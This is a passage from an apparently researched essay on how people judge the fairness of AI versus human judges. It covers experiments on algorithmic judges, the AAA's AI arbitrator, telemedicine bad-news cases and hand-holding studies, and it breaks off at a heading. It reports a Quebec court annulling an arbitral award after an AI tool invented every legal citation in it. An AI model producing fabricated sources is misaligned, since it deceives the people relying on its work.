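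The researchers randomly varied three other things. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly accurate. John either had a hearing or didn't. The decision was either interpretable, because the decision-maker had followed a flowchart that anybody could check, or too complex to describe in simple terms. They used the same two descriptions for humans and algorithms.

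When the algorithm held the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The researchers told participants that this allowed the algorithm to evaluate his credibility and emotions, as a human would. They then asked them to rate how fair the procedure was, from 1 to 7.

The fairness gap was 0.47 points in the human's favour. A hearing and an interpretable decision each raised ratings by about 0.3 points on average.

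The gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. Chen and colleagues found it striking that the gap did not clearly grow with the stakes or with the need for moral judgment. But the figures do rise in the expected order, and only about 550 people read each story. The data are compatible with a gap for the sentence anywhere from 0.25 points smaller to 0.65 points larger than the gap for the refund. The experiment was therefore too small to show that people are as willing to let a machine choose a prison sentence as to let it handle a refund.

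The type of case mattered more than the type of judge. On average, people rated the human arbitrator in the camera dispute 3.59, lower than the 4.42 they gave the algorithm that sent John to prison for 15 years. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, which the seller's terms required John to use.

### What a hearing is worth before a machine

In the first experiment, a hearing seemed to raise the human judge's fairness ratings more than the algorithm's, but the difference could have been due to chance. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail story. The table shows the average ratings, with gaps calculated before rounding.

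| | No hearing | Hearing | Not interpretable | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |
| Fairness gap | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

A hearing raised participants' rating of the algorithm by 0.23 points and their rating of the human judge by 0.36. Chen and colleagues found no reliable difference between these two effects and concluded that a hearing helps both.

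That may slightly overstate how well the machine did, because the first experiment also found a larger benefit for the human (0.47 points) than for the algorithm (0.13). Averaging the two experiments, with more weight on the larger one, gives the human an advantage of 0.17 points, which is at the edge of statistical significance. This average probably exaggerates the difference, since the researchers ran the second experiment because the first had hinted at one. A hearing before a machine has some benefit, but possibly less than a hearing before a person.

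The bottom row of the table also shows that a hearing doesn't close the fairness gap if both kinds of judge offer one. Chen and colleagues propose "algorithmic offsetting", which means giving people something in the machine's procedure that they would not get from the human. An algorithm that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision scored about the same as a human judge who did neither, at roughly 4.4 each.

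This comparison is useful for a court that is too busy to hear everyone. If the alternative is a judge who reads a file for two minutes and signs it, people might think a machine that gives them time to make their case is at least as fair. But the comparison is a poor argument for replacing a judge who already listens.

The experiments also don't show why being heard by the machine helped. John spoke before the decision, so participants may have thought that the algorithm would learn something from him. They may also have responded to the machine socially, as people often do. In older research that Chen and colleagues describe, people rated a computer's performance more favorably when that computer asked for the rating. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to repeat Lind and his co-authors' experiment with a machine, letting people speak to it when it is too late to affect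 the decision. If that still made the procedure seem fairer, people would be getting something from the machine besides a chance to influence it.

The design may have inflated the measured benefit of a hearing. Participants in the versions without a hearing read that hearings sometimes take place but that John did not get one, which makes the absence look like a refusal. On the other hand, about a fifth of participants later misremembered whether John had been heard, which would have made the benefit look smaller.

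A more serious limitation is that the participants spent a few minutes reading about John, a stranger, and guessed how fair his treatment was, whereas the students in the 1990 experiment had spoken or kept silent themselves. People in the studies of written sympathy seemed to care more about who was answering when the trouble was their own, and the same could be true of someone asking not to spend months in jail. The people who read about John also answered before ChatGPT existed, and most probably pictured something like a dictation machine. A current chatbot can ask John what happens to his children if he is locked up, and then ask a sensible follow-up question. It would take a new experiment to find out whether that makes people more comfortable with a chatbot as a judge.

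### Why the machine seemed less fair

One might expect people to mark the machine down because they think it can't listen or understand. Chen and colleagues looked for the reason with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that runs through some belief and the part that doesn't. For the belief that the algorithm is less accurate, the division was

$$\underbrace{-0.594}_{\text{whole gap}}\;\approx\;\underbrace{-0.174}_{\text{through accuracy}}\;+\;\underbrace{-0.419}_{\text{not through accuracy}}.$$

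Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap in perceived fairness between the judge and the algorithm. Beliefs about thoroughness, or whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant facts, accounted for 27%. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and those about whether John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments accounted for only 2%.

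A hearing made both kinds of judge seem fairer, so having a voice does matter. The 2% may only mean that participants thought John had about as much opportunity to speak in front of the algorithm as in front of the judge. If so, a difference in voice could explain little of the difference in fairness.

People thought the algorithm was less accurate than the judge, even though the researchers had told them, in nearly the same words, that both were highly accurate. Part of the fairness gap is therefore a disagreement about who gets more cases right, which better evidence might settle. Chen and colleagues think the gap could shrink or even reverse where algorithms demonstrably do better.

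That is plausible for bail, since a court can count how many defendants fail to return. It seems less plausible for John's prison sentence, because nothing that happens later can show that 15 years was correct rather than 12. The mediation analysis covered only the bail story, so beliefs about accuracy may matter differently in sentencing.

The percentages are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to a human or an algorithm, but they couldn't randomly assign beliefs, and they acknowledge that their analysis depends on strong assumptions that nobody can check. Participants also rated fairness before they answered the questions about accuracy, thoroughness, understanding and voice, so someone who had just called the algorithm unfair may have given it a low score for accuracy to be consistent. Together, the four beliefs still leave nearly 30% of the gap unexplained, and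 some of that may be a plain preference for a human judge.

### A human who barely looks

If people worry that a machine will miss something, an obvious remedy is to have a human check its work. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 7,651 participants. They judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

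Adding human review eliminated the fairness gap, even when the review was brief. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Tinbergen Institute, 2025), an earlier account of the research, explains that some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one.

This is somewhat at odds with the earlier finding that beliefs about thoroughness explained over a quarter of the gap. If people want someone to consider all the facts, a thorough reviewer should reassure them more than a hurried one. Perhaps they trust the algorithm to be thorough once a person can overrule it. Or perhaps just mentioning a human judge makes the procedure feel familiar, and few people think about what the judge does.

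The remedy worked fully for White participants and for conservatives, but only partly for Black liberals. In the 2025 account, Black participants also saw a smaller difference between human and robot courts initially. Both results may arise because people who expect less fairness from human judges are less reassured by having one.

In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues warn that these results could encourage "human-washing", the use of token human review to make an automated decision look legitimate. Suppose a court has 100 bail cases a day. Judges who spend half an hour on each, checking the algorithm's recommendation against the file, need 50 hours in total, while judges who spend one minute on each need an hour and 40 minutes. The public thinks both procedures are equally fair, so a court that cares about its reputation and its budget has an incentive to choose the quicker one.

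A judge who spends a minute on a file can catch an obviously absurd recommendation. But she is unlikely to notice that the algorithm has counted somebody else's conviction against John, and she has no time to hear him explain the mistake. Laws that require human review have the same problem, because nobody can tell from a signature how long the reviewer spent on the case.

Hearings have a similar weakness. The 1990 experiment shows that people value being heard for its own sake, which is usually taken as good news. But it also shows that an authority can make people feel better about a decision by letting them talk after it has already decided. In their first paper, Chen and colleagues worried that somebody might build AI judges that hold extensive hearings and ignore them. A machine makes this easy, since it can let everyone speak for as long as they like.

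### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

Arbitration is a private alternative to court, in which the parties agree to accept the decision of an arbitrator instead of a judge. On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) made an AI arbitrator available for construction disputes between two parties who want a decision based on documents alone. Nobody testifies in such cases, and the parties would not have spoken to a human arbitrator either.

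AAA-ICDR (2025), which is the association together with its international division, describes a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The parties opt in. Those who don't want the AI arbitrator keep the ordinary procedure with a human.
2. They submit their documents and arguments.
3. The AI sets out its understanding of what they have submitted, and the parties review and validate it.
4. The AI works out a proposed decision. The association trained it on past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled.
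5. A human arbitrator reviews the result, revises it if necessary, and authorises it. Only then does it become an award.

The third step is the most interesting. Suppose a roofer claims $30,000 for extra work, and the AI's summary says that the owner's site manager approved the work in conversation. The roofer can reply that the manager approved it in an email that is in the file. If a human arbitrator had misread the file the same way, the roofer would normally have found out only when she received the award, too late to do much about it.

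So the check shows her that the decision-maker has understood her case before deciding it, which people in documents-only cases rarely get to see. It should also help with the worry about thoroughness, because she can see if the summary leaves out an argument. A human arbitrator could send out a summary too, but would need hours to write what the AI can produce in seconds.

Still, checking the summary gives the roofer only part of a hearing. She can tell whether the AI has understood her argument, but not whether it gave the argument any weight. She checks the summary before the AI produces its reasoning, so she can't respond if, for example, it later misreads a clause about written approval. The association could fix this by also showing the parties a draft of the decision, much as some American judges publish a tentative ruling and then let the lawyers argue about it.

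Who hears the roofer depends on who actually decides her case. If the AI decides and the human just signs, she has addressed the decision-maker, but it is a machine. If the human decides, she has had a hearing only if the human reads what she submitted, not just the AI's summary and draft. Reading everything would use up much of the time that the AI is supposed to save.

The association says humans are at the core of every decision, but its announcement doesn't specify how much of the file the arbitrator must read, or give figures for the system's accuracy, its cost or the number of cases. The most useful figure would be how often human arbitrators change the AI's proposed decision. A very low rate could mean either that the AI is excellent or that the arbitrators aren't checking its work. The association could find out which by putting deliberate errors in drafts for practice cases and counting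 how many the arbitrators catch.

Construction companies are probably the easiest users for an AI arbitrator to satisfy. They have lawyers, they deal with disputes regularly, and many would rather have a quick answer about an invoice than a sympathetic listener. The association plans to extend the arbitrator to other industries and kinds of case, and to larger claims. A customer with a smudged camera, who never really chose arbitration, may be harder to satisfy.

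### A human hearing followed by a machine's reasons

In a Montreal dispute, the parties chose a human arbitrator and spoke to him in person, but the award they received contained reasons that an AI tool had supplied.

The case is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Centre de Santé Osman, which provides residential care for adults, sought about $1.2 million from a public health authority for August 2019 to July 2022. It said it had beds available during that time but the authority had paid it nothing. The authority issued its final refusal in November 2021. Their agreement gave Osman 90 days to dispute the refusal in writing, but the association that represents such homes did not send the notice until August 2024.

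The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing in July 2025 to decide whether the claim was too late. Both sides presented their arguments. A month later, he dismissed the claim as too late.

Osman and the association then asked the court to annul the arbitrator's award. They argued that Quebec law doesn't let a contract shorten the normal three-year limit for such claims. They also argued that the award relied on cases and legal writings that don't exist, which suggested that the arbitrator had used AI to draft it. On 22 April 2026 Judge Martin Sheehan annulled the award. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), an AI tool had invented every legal citation in it, and this was the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

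The grounds for the ruling matter more here than the fake citations. A Quebec court can't annul an award for being wrong, even if the decision is "surprising, or even legally tenuous", as the Quebec Superior Court put it. If Jeanniot had misunderstood the law by himself, Osman would probably have had to accept the award. But a court can annul an award if the arbitrator didn't follow the proper procedure, and Sheehan found that Jeanniot hadn't.

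According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, parties choose an arbitrator for his own expertise and judgment, so he may not hand the substance of his reasoning to an AI tool without sufficient review. Sookman (2026) traces the ruling to an old maxim, "he who decides must hear", which means that a party has truly had a hearing only if the person who listened also decides.

By that standard, a human hearing is worth little if the human then lets something else do the thinking. Osman had half a day with the arbitrator, who listened to everything, and it even withdrew a separate complaint that he had violated its right to be heard. The problem arose afterwards, when what he wrote no longer depended on what he had heard.

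The ruling protects more than accuracy. The parties got 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). That arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again under the same 90-day limit. Osman would then lose twice for the same reason, but the second time a person it had agreed to would have done the reasoning.

The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the court said an award may stand if AI played only a minimal or secondary part, but in this award the non-existent sources formed the core of the reasoning. Two faults are hard to separate here. Jeanniot delegated his reasoning, and the tool invented sources. If the tool had cited real cases, he would still have delegated his reasoning, but probably nobody would have known.

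Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect overreliance on AI when there are no such obvious mistakes. Detection will get harder as AI tools invent fewer citations. A court could demand the arbitrator's drafts and his exchanges with the AI tool, but arbitrators deliberate in confidence. According to Gleiss Lutz, the court thought that using the tool had itself breached this confidentiality.

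It is also unclear how much this differs from the help judges already get. American judges often sign opinions their clerks have drafted, and few people think this denies the parties a hearing. The judge is supposed to decide the case before the clerk writes the draft, and to check the draft afterwards. If that is what makes the practice acceptable, it should be about as acceptable for an arbitrator to tell an AI tool what he has decided and why, and then check every line. The AAA's arbitrators start from a decision the AI has already proposed, which is harder to defend on this ground, although the parties have agreed to it.

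### Whether a judge must be able to stand in the dock

Agreement can't settle whether a machine should judge a criminal case, because defendants don't choose their judges. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, that defendants should have human judges even if machines become more accurate.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson start from the idea that citizens of a democracy govern one another as equals. Someone who judges a fellow citizen should therefore be someone who could, in principle, change places with them. They call this role-reversibility and treat the criminal jury as the clearest example. A juror who votes to convict a man of theft could herself be accused of theft next year and be judged by other citizens. An AI judge can't go to prison and has no family that depends on its income,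 so the people it judges can never judge it in the same way, however good its verdicts are.

Part of the appeal of this argument is psychological. A juror who thinks "that could have been me" may take more care over the evidence. But this is a claim about results, and a machine that processed the evidence as carefully would answer it. The claim about equality, by contrast, would hold even if the machine and the jury always reached the same verdict. It also rules out human-washing, where a judge signs whatever the algorithm recommends, because she hasn't judged anybody even though she could be put on trial herself.

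Other scholars think that results should decide the question. Eugene Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots*, from the same year, proposed having a panel of experts compare opinions by human and AI judges without knowing which is which. If the panel finds the AI's opinions at least as persuasive, he sees no good reason to reject the AI as a judge. His test for the fairness of AI judges, as quoted by Chen and colleagues, is "only whether they are at least as fair as human judges," so they don't have to be perfectly fair. Aziz Huq examined the case for a right to a human decision in 2020 and found it weak. He pointed to the damage that human judges' discretion has done and preferred a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The fact that a judge could, in theory, go to prison too is little comfort to a defendant who gets three extra years because of that judge's prejudice.

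Human judges also often fail the test of role-reversibility if it requires that they could face the very same decision themselves. An immigration judge who is a citizen can't be deported from her own country, and an adult who sentences a 15-year-old can no longer be sentenced as a juvenile. A weaker version requires only that the judge be the kind of being who could suffer something similar. That version is easier to satisfy, but it depends less on equality between citizens and more on the capacity to suffer.

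Another objection is that people could choose an AI judge together. Suppose a country votes to let an algorithm decide bail for everyone, including the legislators who passed the law and the engineers who built the system. Any of them could be arrested and face the same algorithm, so nobody has placed themselves above others in the way Brennan-Marquez and Henderson feared.

They could answer that voting for a rule is different from judging a person. The citizens who approved the algorithm never considered John Smith, and nobody who could have been in his place looked at his case before he went to jail. This seems right, but the same is true of a lot of law. A mandatory minimum sentence fixes part of a defendant's punishment before anyone has met him, and in John's case it guaranteed him at least five years whoever the judge was.

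The argument is most persuasive about verdicts of guilt, in which a community condemns one of its members. The argument has little to do with the roofer's invoice, because an arbitrator who rejects the invoice isn't condemning her. Bail is harder to place because denying it rests largely on a forecast, which an algorithm may make better than a judge, but also puts someone in jail whom no jury has convicted.

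## Being there: a doctor on a video screen tells a man he is dying

People may mind where a human decision-maker is, even when the decision is right. On 3 March 2019 an ambulance took Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease, to the Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California, because he was struggling to breathe. That night or the next (news reports differ), a nurse told his granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm, that a doctor would be making his rounds. A machine rolled into the intensive care room, and a doctor Wilharm didn't recognise appeared on its screen.

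The doctor said the results were back and "there's no lung left", according to CBS News' *Fremont Kaiser Patient Told He's Dying Via Tele-Robot Doctor Visit* (2019). The machine was on Quintana's right, the side where he didn't hear well, and couldn't move round to his left, so Wilharm had to repeat the doctor's words to him. When she asked whether the next step was hospice care at home, the doctor said he didn't know whether Quintana would get home. Quintana died on 5 March.

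His family had known he was dying, but his granddaughter Wilharm had thought this visit was routine. "Our point is the delivery," she said, according to Advisory Board (2019). Quintana's daughter Catherine thought video was fine for ordinary news, but that news like this "should be done by a human being and not a machine". A nurse was in the room but stayed silent, according to MPR News' *In telling man he would soon die, technology overwhelms humanity* (2019). Wilharm told ABC7 News that the machine couldn't come close enough to her grandfather and that the doctor was reading a script.

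Kaiser said it regretted falling short of the family's expectations but objected to the word "robot" because a doctor had been speaking live by video. Kaiser's policy was to have a nurse or doctor in the room for every such call, and the technology let a small hospital consult a critical-care specialist at any hour. Michelle Gaskill-Hames, a senior vice president, said that the video visit followed earlier in-person visits and was not used to deliver the initial diagnosis. According to WPXI, the hospital also said that a doctor had spoken to the family face to face earlier that day.

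### What a doctor at the bedside could have done

Catherine Quintana's wording seems odd at first, because a human doctor did tell her father he was dying, and the doctor was right. But he spoke over video, so the case comes close to separating bodily presence from the other things people get from a human doctor.

It is hard to tell how much of the family's distress came from the doctor being on a screen, because the visit went wrong in other ways too. The doctor was a stranger, nobody had warned Wilharm that the news would be serious, and the patient couldn't hear. The same problems would have upset the family if the doctor had been in the room. Headphones, and a nurse who explained what was coming, might have spared them a good deal of distress even with the doctor on video.

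A doctor's presence could reassure a patient partly because it takes time she could spend with someone else. Coming to the bedside signals that this patient matters, much as Perry argued about the effort behind written sympathy. But a video call also takes a doctor's time, so the doctor in Fremont saved himself only the journey.

A doctor in the room can also notice more and do something about it. If a man turns his head to hear, she can walk round to the other side of the bed. She can find his granddaughter a chair, raise his pillow or send someone to phone his wife. The doctor on the screen couldn't do any of these small things, and being unable to move round the bed mattered most.

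A doctor in the room can also stay after giving the news. People often think of their questions only once the news has sunk in, and by then a video call may be over. After the call, Quintana told Wilharm who should get which of his belongings and made her promise to look after her grandmother. In effect, Wilharm did most of what a doctor in the room is supposed to do. She repeated the news so that he could hear it, asked what would happen next and was there afterwards, while taking in the news herself.

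The silent nurse's presence doesn't seem to have comforted anyone. Patients make the same complaint about doctors who are in the room but not paying attention. *Perceptions of, Barriers to, and Facilitators of the Use of AI*, a review of 13 articles on AI in primary care by Martínez-Martínez, Martínez-Alfonso and colleagues (2025), quotes a patient who wanted a doctor "present with me in a conversation and not staring at the computer". People apparently want attention from someone who can act on what they notice, and being in the room doesn't guarantee either the attention or the ability to act.

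### What warmth adds to a treatment

Some evidence suggests that a practitioner's manner can affect symptoms as well as feelings. In *Components of placebo effect*, Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues (2008) studied 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome, which causes pain and bowel trouble without visible damage. They randomly assigned patients to either a waiting list or sham acupuncture, which uses blunt needles that don't pierce the skin.

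Half of the patients who had the sham treatment met a practitioner who hardly talked to them. The other half first talked for about 45 minutes with a practitioner who asked about their illness and their lives, listened, sympathized and was confident that the treatment would help. After three weeks, 28% of the patients on the waiting list reported adequate relief, compared with 44% of those who had the sham treatment with little conversation and 62% of those who had it with the warm practitioner. The practitioner's manner added 18 percentage points, about as much as the sham treatment itself.

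These patients reported their own symptoms, and some may have overstated their improvement because they liked the person treating them. The practitioners also knew which patients they were supposed to be warm to. A reader responding to *Components of placebo effect* pointed out that the practitioners controlled how hard the blunt needle pressed on the skin, so the two groups may not have had the same sham treatment. The warm version combined sympathy, optimism and a lot of extra time, so nobody can tell which helped.

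A 2017 experiment by Lauren Howe and colleagues avoided some of these problems. A health worker pricked the skin of 164 volunteers with histamine, which raises an itchy bump, and then applied a cream with no active ingredient. The health worker told some volunteers that the cream would reduce the reaction and others that it would increase it. The researchers also varied whether the health worker seemed warm or distant, and competent or unsure. Howe, Leibowitz and Crum (2019), in *When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"*, later built a theory around the idea that patients judge a doctor on warmth and competence.

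The researchers, quoted by Stanford Medicine, said the cream shrank the bump only when the health worker was both warm and competent. When the health worker was colder and less competent, a hopeful message about the cream had no effect. They measured the bump itself, so the participants' politeness can't explain this. But they divided 164 people among eight combinations of message and manner, about 20 in each, so the result needs repeating.

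The most likely explanation is that people more readily believe a prediction from someone who seems to know the job and care about them. A doctor who came across that way might have helped Quintana believe that morphine would make his breathing easier, but wouldn't have given him more time.

But neither experiment tested presence, because both the warm and the cold practitioners were in the room. The signs of warmth that Howe and colleagues list include smiling, making eye contact, introducing oneself, listening, and asking about the patient's life outside the hospital. A doctor can do all of these on a screen, and being at the bedside doesn't guarantee any of them. Steve Pantilat, then chief of palliative medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told reporters who asked about Quintana that video meetings could be warm and intimate, and that not every conversation in person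 has empathy.

### Bad news from a distance

To test whether physical presence matters, researchers have to compare bad news that a person delivers face to face with bad news that a person delivers remotely. *The Disclosure of Bad News Over the Phone vs. in Person* (Mueller, Beck and colleagues, 2023) covers 11 studies that did this, four of them randomised trials. The news was a cancer diagnosis or a genetic test result showing a high risk of disease.

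Patients who heard the news by telephone were not clearly worse off later. They were 0.10 standard deviations more anxious and 0.10 more depressed than those who heard in person, and had about the same level of post-traumatic stress. Each figure comes from fewer than 300 patients, so the data are compatible with no effect or a moderate one, up to 0.35 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.49 for depression.

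The trial closest to Quintana's case took place in Denmark, among people with suspected cancer in or around the lungs. Of 492 eligible patients, 255 agreed to be randomly assigned to get their results by telephone or in person. Among the 170 who could be compared four weeks later, anxiety and depression did not differ significantly between the two groups. Another 151 patients refused random assignment, and 105 of them chose the telephone. In an American trial of genetic testing, by contrast, many people declined to take part because they wanted to hear their results in person.

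Satisfaction varied just as much. Among 434 American cancer patients, those who learned of their diagnosis by telephone gave the experience an average score of 47, and those who learned in person gave it 68. But in a British study of breast biopsies, 88% of women who got bad news by telephone were satisfied, compared with 66% of those who got it face to face. Of the women who were telephoned, 84% had their results within a week of the biopsy, while 41% of those who waited for an appointment did.

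Neither study was randomised, so other differences between the groups, such as how long the doctor talked, may have affected the results. Still, the British result shows that insisting on presence makes people wait. Quintana died within a day or two of the call and used some of that time to settle his affairs. A doctor who drove in the next morning might have been kinder but left him fewer hours to do so.

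The largest trial, *Telehealth vs In-Person Early Palliative Care for Patients With Advanced Lung Cancer* (Greer, Temel and colleagues, 2024), followed 1,250 people recently diagnosed with advanced lung cancer at 22 American cancer centres. They were due to see a specialist in palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and distress, at least every four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to meet in person or by video. Each specialist treated patients in both groups, so neither group had kinder doctors than the other.

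The researchers had decided to call the two methods equivalent if quality of life after 24 weeks differed by less than four points on a scale from 0 to 136. The video group averaged 99.7 and the in-person group 97.7, and the margin of error around that difference just stayed within the four-point limit. Patients in the two groups were about equally satisfied and had similar levels of anxiety and depression.

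This is good evidence for video, but the patients in the video group first met their specialist in person, to establish rapport. The trial therefore compared seeing the specialist in person throughout with doing so only at the start. Quintana had also had visits in person, as Kaiser could point out, but apparently not from the doctor on the screen, and patients may come to trust a particular doctor rather than the hospital.

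Caregivers attended 37% of the video visits and 50% of those in person. The researchers had expected more relatives and friends to join by video, since nobody would have to travel. Perhaps patients who don't need a lift to the clinic are less likely to have someone with them. If so, a patient on a video visit may have neither the doctor nor family in the room.

Only 620 of the 1,250 patients had scores in the 24-week comparison, and average quality of life over months is a poor measure of distress on a single evening. In the studies that Mueller and colleagues used to measure distress, trained staff gave the news, and the patients usually had weeks or years to live. None of this research tested what happened in Fremont, where a stranger told a man who could barely breathe that he had days to live. The evidence suggests that most bad news can be given by telephone or video without lasting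 harm if the person giving it does so well, but it doesn't show whether this is still true when the patient has only days to live.

### What patients say about a machine in the doctor's place

So far the doctor on the screen has been human. Replacing the doctor with software takes away more than presence, and patients say they would dislike it.

*Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Foresman, Biro and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session with 17 patients and relatives in the Washington area. The participants met in small groups to discuss five uses of AI, and rated how comfortable they would be with each from 1 to 5.

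| Use of AI | Average comfort |
|---|---|
| Takes notes while the doctor talks to the patient | 4.24 |
| Finds a slipped disc on a scan, which a radiologist confirms | 4.00 |
| Suggests an HIV test to the doctor | 3.94 |
| Discusses test results with the patient in a chat | 3.68 |
| Appears as a virtual human and tells the patient that she has diabetes | 1.68 |

In the virtual-human example, a doctor had made the diagnosis and the AI delivered it without the doctor there, so fear of a wrong diagnosis is unlikely to explain the low score. People accepted AI that diagnosed them, provided a doctor checked the result, but objected to AI that broke the news. That is close to the Quintana family's view, even though the participants were thinking about diabetes, which is much less frightening than imminent death. One participant gave the example of a brain tumour, which they didn't want to hear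 about from an AI.

Seventeen people are too few to represent patients in general, and 11 of them had a master's degree or a doctorate. They also rated a one-minute description, and someone who has never met a convincing virtual human may imagine something worse, or better, than the real thing.

In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use*, Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people about to have a hip replaced in Berlin whether they would rather get information from an AI without a doctor, or worse information from a doctor. On average the patients preferred the doctor, but their ratings mostly fell between a slight preference and a moderate one, even though they strongly agreed that a doctor was essential to the process.

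A patient who accepts worse information before an operation for the sake of a doctor's company may consent to a risk she hasn't understood. But the question was hypothetical, and nobody had to go without information to get a doctor, so patients who said they would accept worse information might not actually make that choice. Donner and colleagues' patients also had some reason to doubt that the AI would be better. When 12 of them put questions to an ordinary version of ChatGPT through a doctor, who typed them in and read out the replies, 15 of the 39 answers contained errors, which the doctors then corrected. When the chatbot could draw on the hospital's own guidance, 5 of 52 answers contained errors. Those were 2024 models, and current ones should do better.

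### The fear of being treated as average

One explanation for these preferences is that people think a machine will overlook what is unusual about them. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge named this worry "uniqueness neglect" in their 2019 paper *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiments, people were less willing to use a medical service, and would pay less for it, when a computer provided it instead of a human. People who saw themselves as more unusual than others were more reluctant. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the computer's care as personalised, when participants were choosing for someone else, and when the computer only advised a human doctor.

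The worry has persisted as the technology has changed since 2019. In Foresman and colleagues' session, a participant asked how one algorithm could allow for everyone's different diets and habits. A patient in Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' review had both multiple sclerosis and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, and could never tell which was causing her pain. She said that if she couldn't tell, an AI certainly couldn't. Qin and colleagues' finding about decisions that need tailoring is consistent with this worry.

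Her reasoning isn't quite right, because a test or a pattern in her records might distinguish two pains that feel the same to her. Software that uses information about a patient's diet, or their whole medical history, can take more details into account than a doctor with ten minutes. That should reassure some patients, as the personalised description did in Longoni and colleagues' experiments.

Quintana's case shows that a human can also neglect what is particular about a patient. The doctor had Quintana's test results and knew what they meant, but he needed to know that Quintana heard better on one side and to be able to move to that side.

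### When the alternative is a rushed doctor or nobody

Many patients don't have an attentive doctor at the bedside, so it may be unfair to compare screens and machines with one. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that good primary care for 2,500 patients would take a doctor 27 hours a day. A doctor who works nine hours a day can give each patient a third of the time they need. In *Clinician Perceptions of Barriers and Facilitators for Delivering Early Integrated Palliative Care*, a survey of 48 clinicians at the 22 centres in the lung cancer trial, 92% agreed that video widens access. A patient who lives hours from the nearest specialist may be able to see one only by video.

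Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 36 kidney transplant patients in Germany, many with a relative or friend present. Twenty-eight feared that AI would make their care less personal, but some thought an AI might seem more attentive than a doctor who is short of time.

The Berlin study offers a hint of this. The 12 patients who put their questions only to a doctor asked 20 in total, while the 12 who used ordinary ChatGPT asked 39 and the 12 who used a version with the hospital's guidance asked 52. People may ask more when they don't feel they are holding somebody up, like the bereaved man who told ChatGPT things because he wasn't being a burden. But the researchers assigned patients in the order they arrived, not at random. A doctor also sat with all of them, so the result is better evidence for an AI that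 helps a doctor answer questions than for one that works alone.

An AI with a voice and a face on a bedside tablet could do some of what the doctor in Fremont didn't. It could show its words in large type for a man who is hard of hearing. It could explain the news again at three in the morning, answer a daughter who arrives late, call a nurse when he seems distressed, and stay until he died. It couldn't do physical things such as fetch a chair. It would also give up nothing by staying, so he couldn't take its company as a sign that somebody had put him first.

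An Australian family doctor in Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' review went further, saying that the point of a doctor is to give suffering meaning and that a computer can't do this because it "does not know what it means to live or die". If that is right, an AI couldn't give suffering meaning however good its bedside manner became. But the doctor on the screen did know what it means to die, at least as well as any other doctor does, and the family still felt that nobody had been there. Being mortal may be necessary for giving that kind of comfort, but it wasn't enough in this case.

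A hospital can get the specialist's knowledge from a distance and have someone on the ward tell the patient. The specialist could first call the nurse or the ward doctor, explain the results and agree on what to say. One of them would then sit on the side where Quintana heard better, tell him the news with the specialist on the screen for questions, and stay after the call ended. AI could take over some of the specialist's part without much loss to the patient. Telling a patient this way would take perhaps half an hour of a nurse's time, which a hospital that brings in screens or AI to save on staff may be reluctant to give, though Kaiser already had a nurse in the room with Quintana.

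## Comforting touch: people, objects and robots compared

The nurse in Ernest Quintana's room could also have held his hand. In *Lending a Hand* (2006), Coan, Schaefer and Davidson tested how hand-holding affects a frightened person. They scanned the brains of 16 happily married women, each with electrodes on one ankle. A red X on the screen meant a 20% chance of an electric shock within about ten seconds, and a blue O meant no shock. Each woman went through a series of these signals once while holding her husband's hand, once while holding the hand of a man she couldn't see and hadn't met, and once while holding nobody's hand.

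The women found the experience less unpleasant when holding their husband's hand than when holding the stranger's or none. Holding either hand reduced activity in some brain regions that respond to threat, and the husband's hand reduced it in more of them. In a few regions, the wives with the happiest marriages responded least while holding their husband's hand. But the researchers included only couples with good marriages, and 16 women are too few for that correlation to be reliable.

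A larger experiment, *Relationship status and perceived support in the social regulation of neural responses* (2017), used the same threat with 110 men and women from more varied backgrounds. A familiar partner's hand again reduced both distress and the brain's response, with no clear difference between spouses, dates and friends. A stranger's hand had no detectable effect, whereas in the earlier experiment it had helped a little, though less than a partner's.

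*The Social Modulation of Pain*, a review of such experiments, points out that holding a male stranger's hand can be awkward, which might cancel out any comfort. Coan and his co-authors also didn't measure how hard the women squeezed.

### How a hand might comfort

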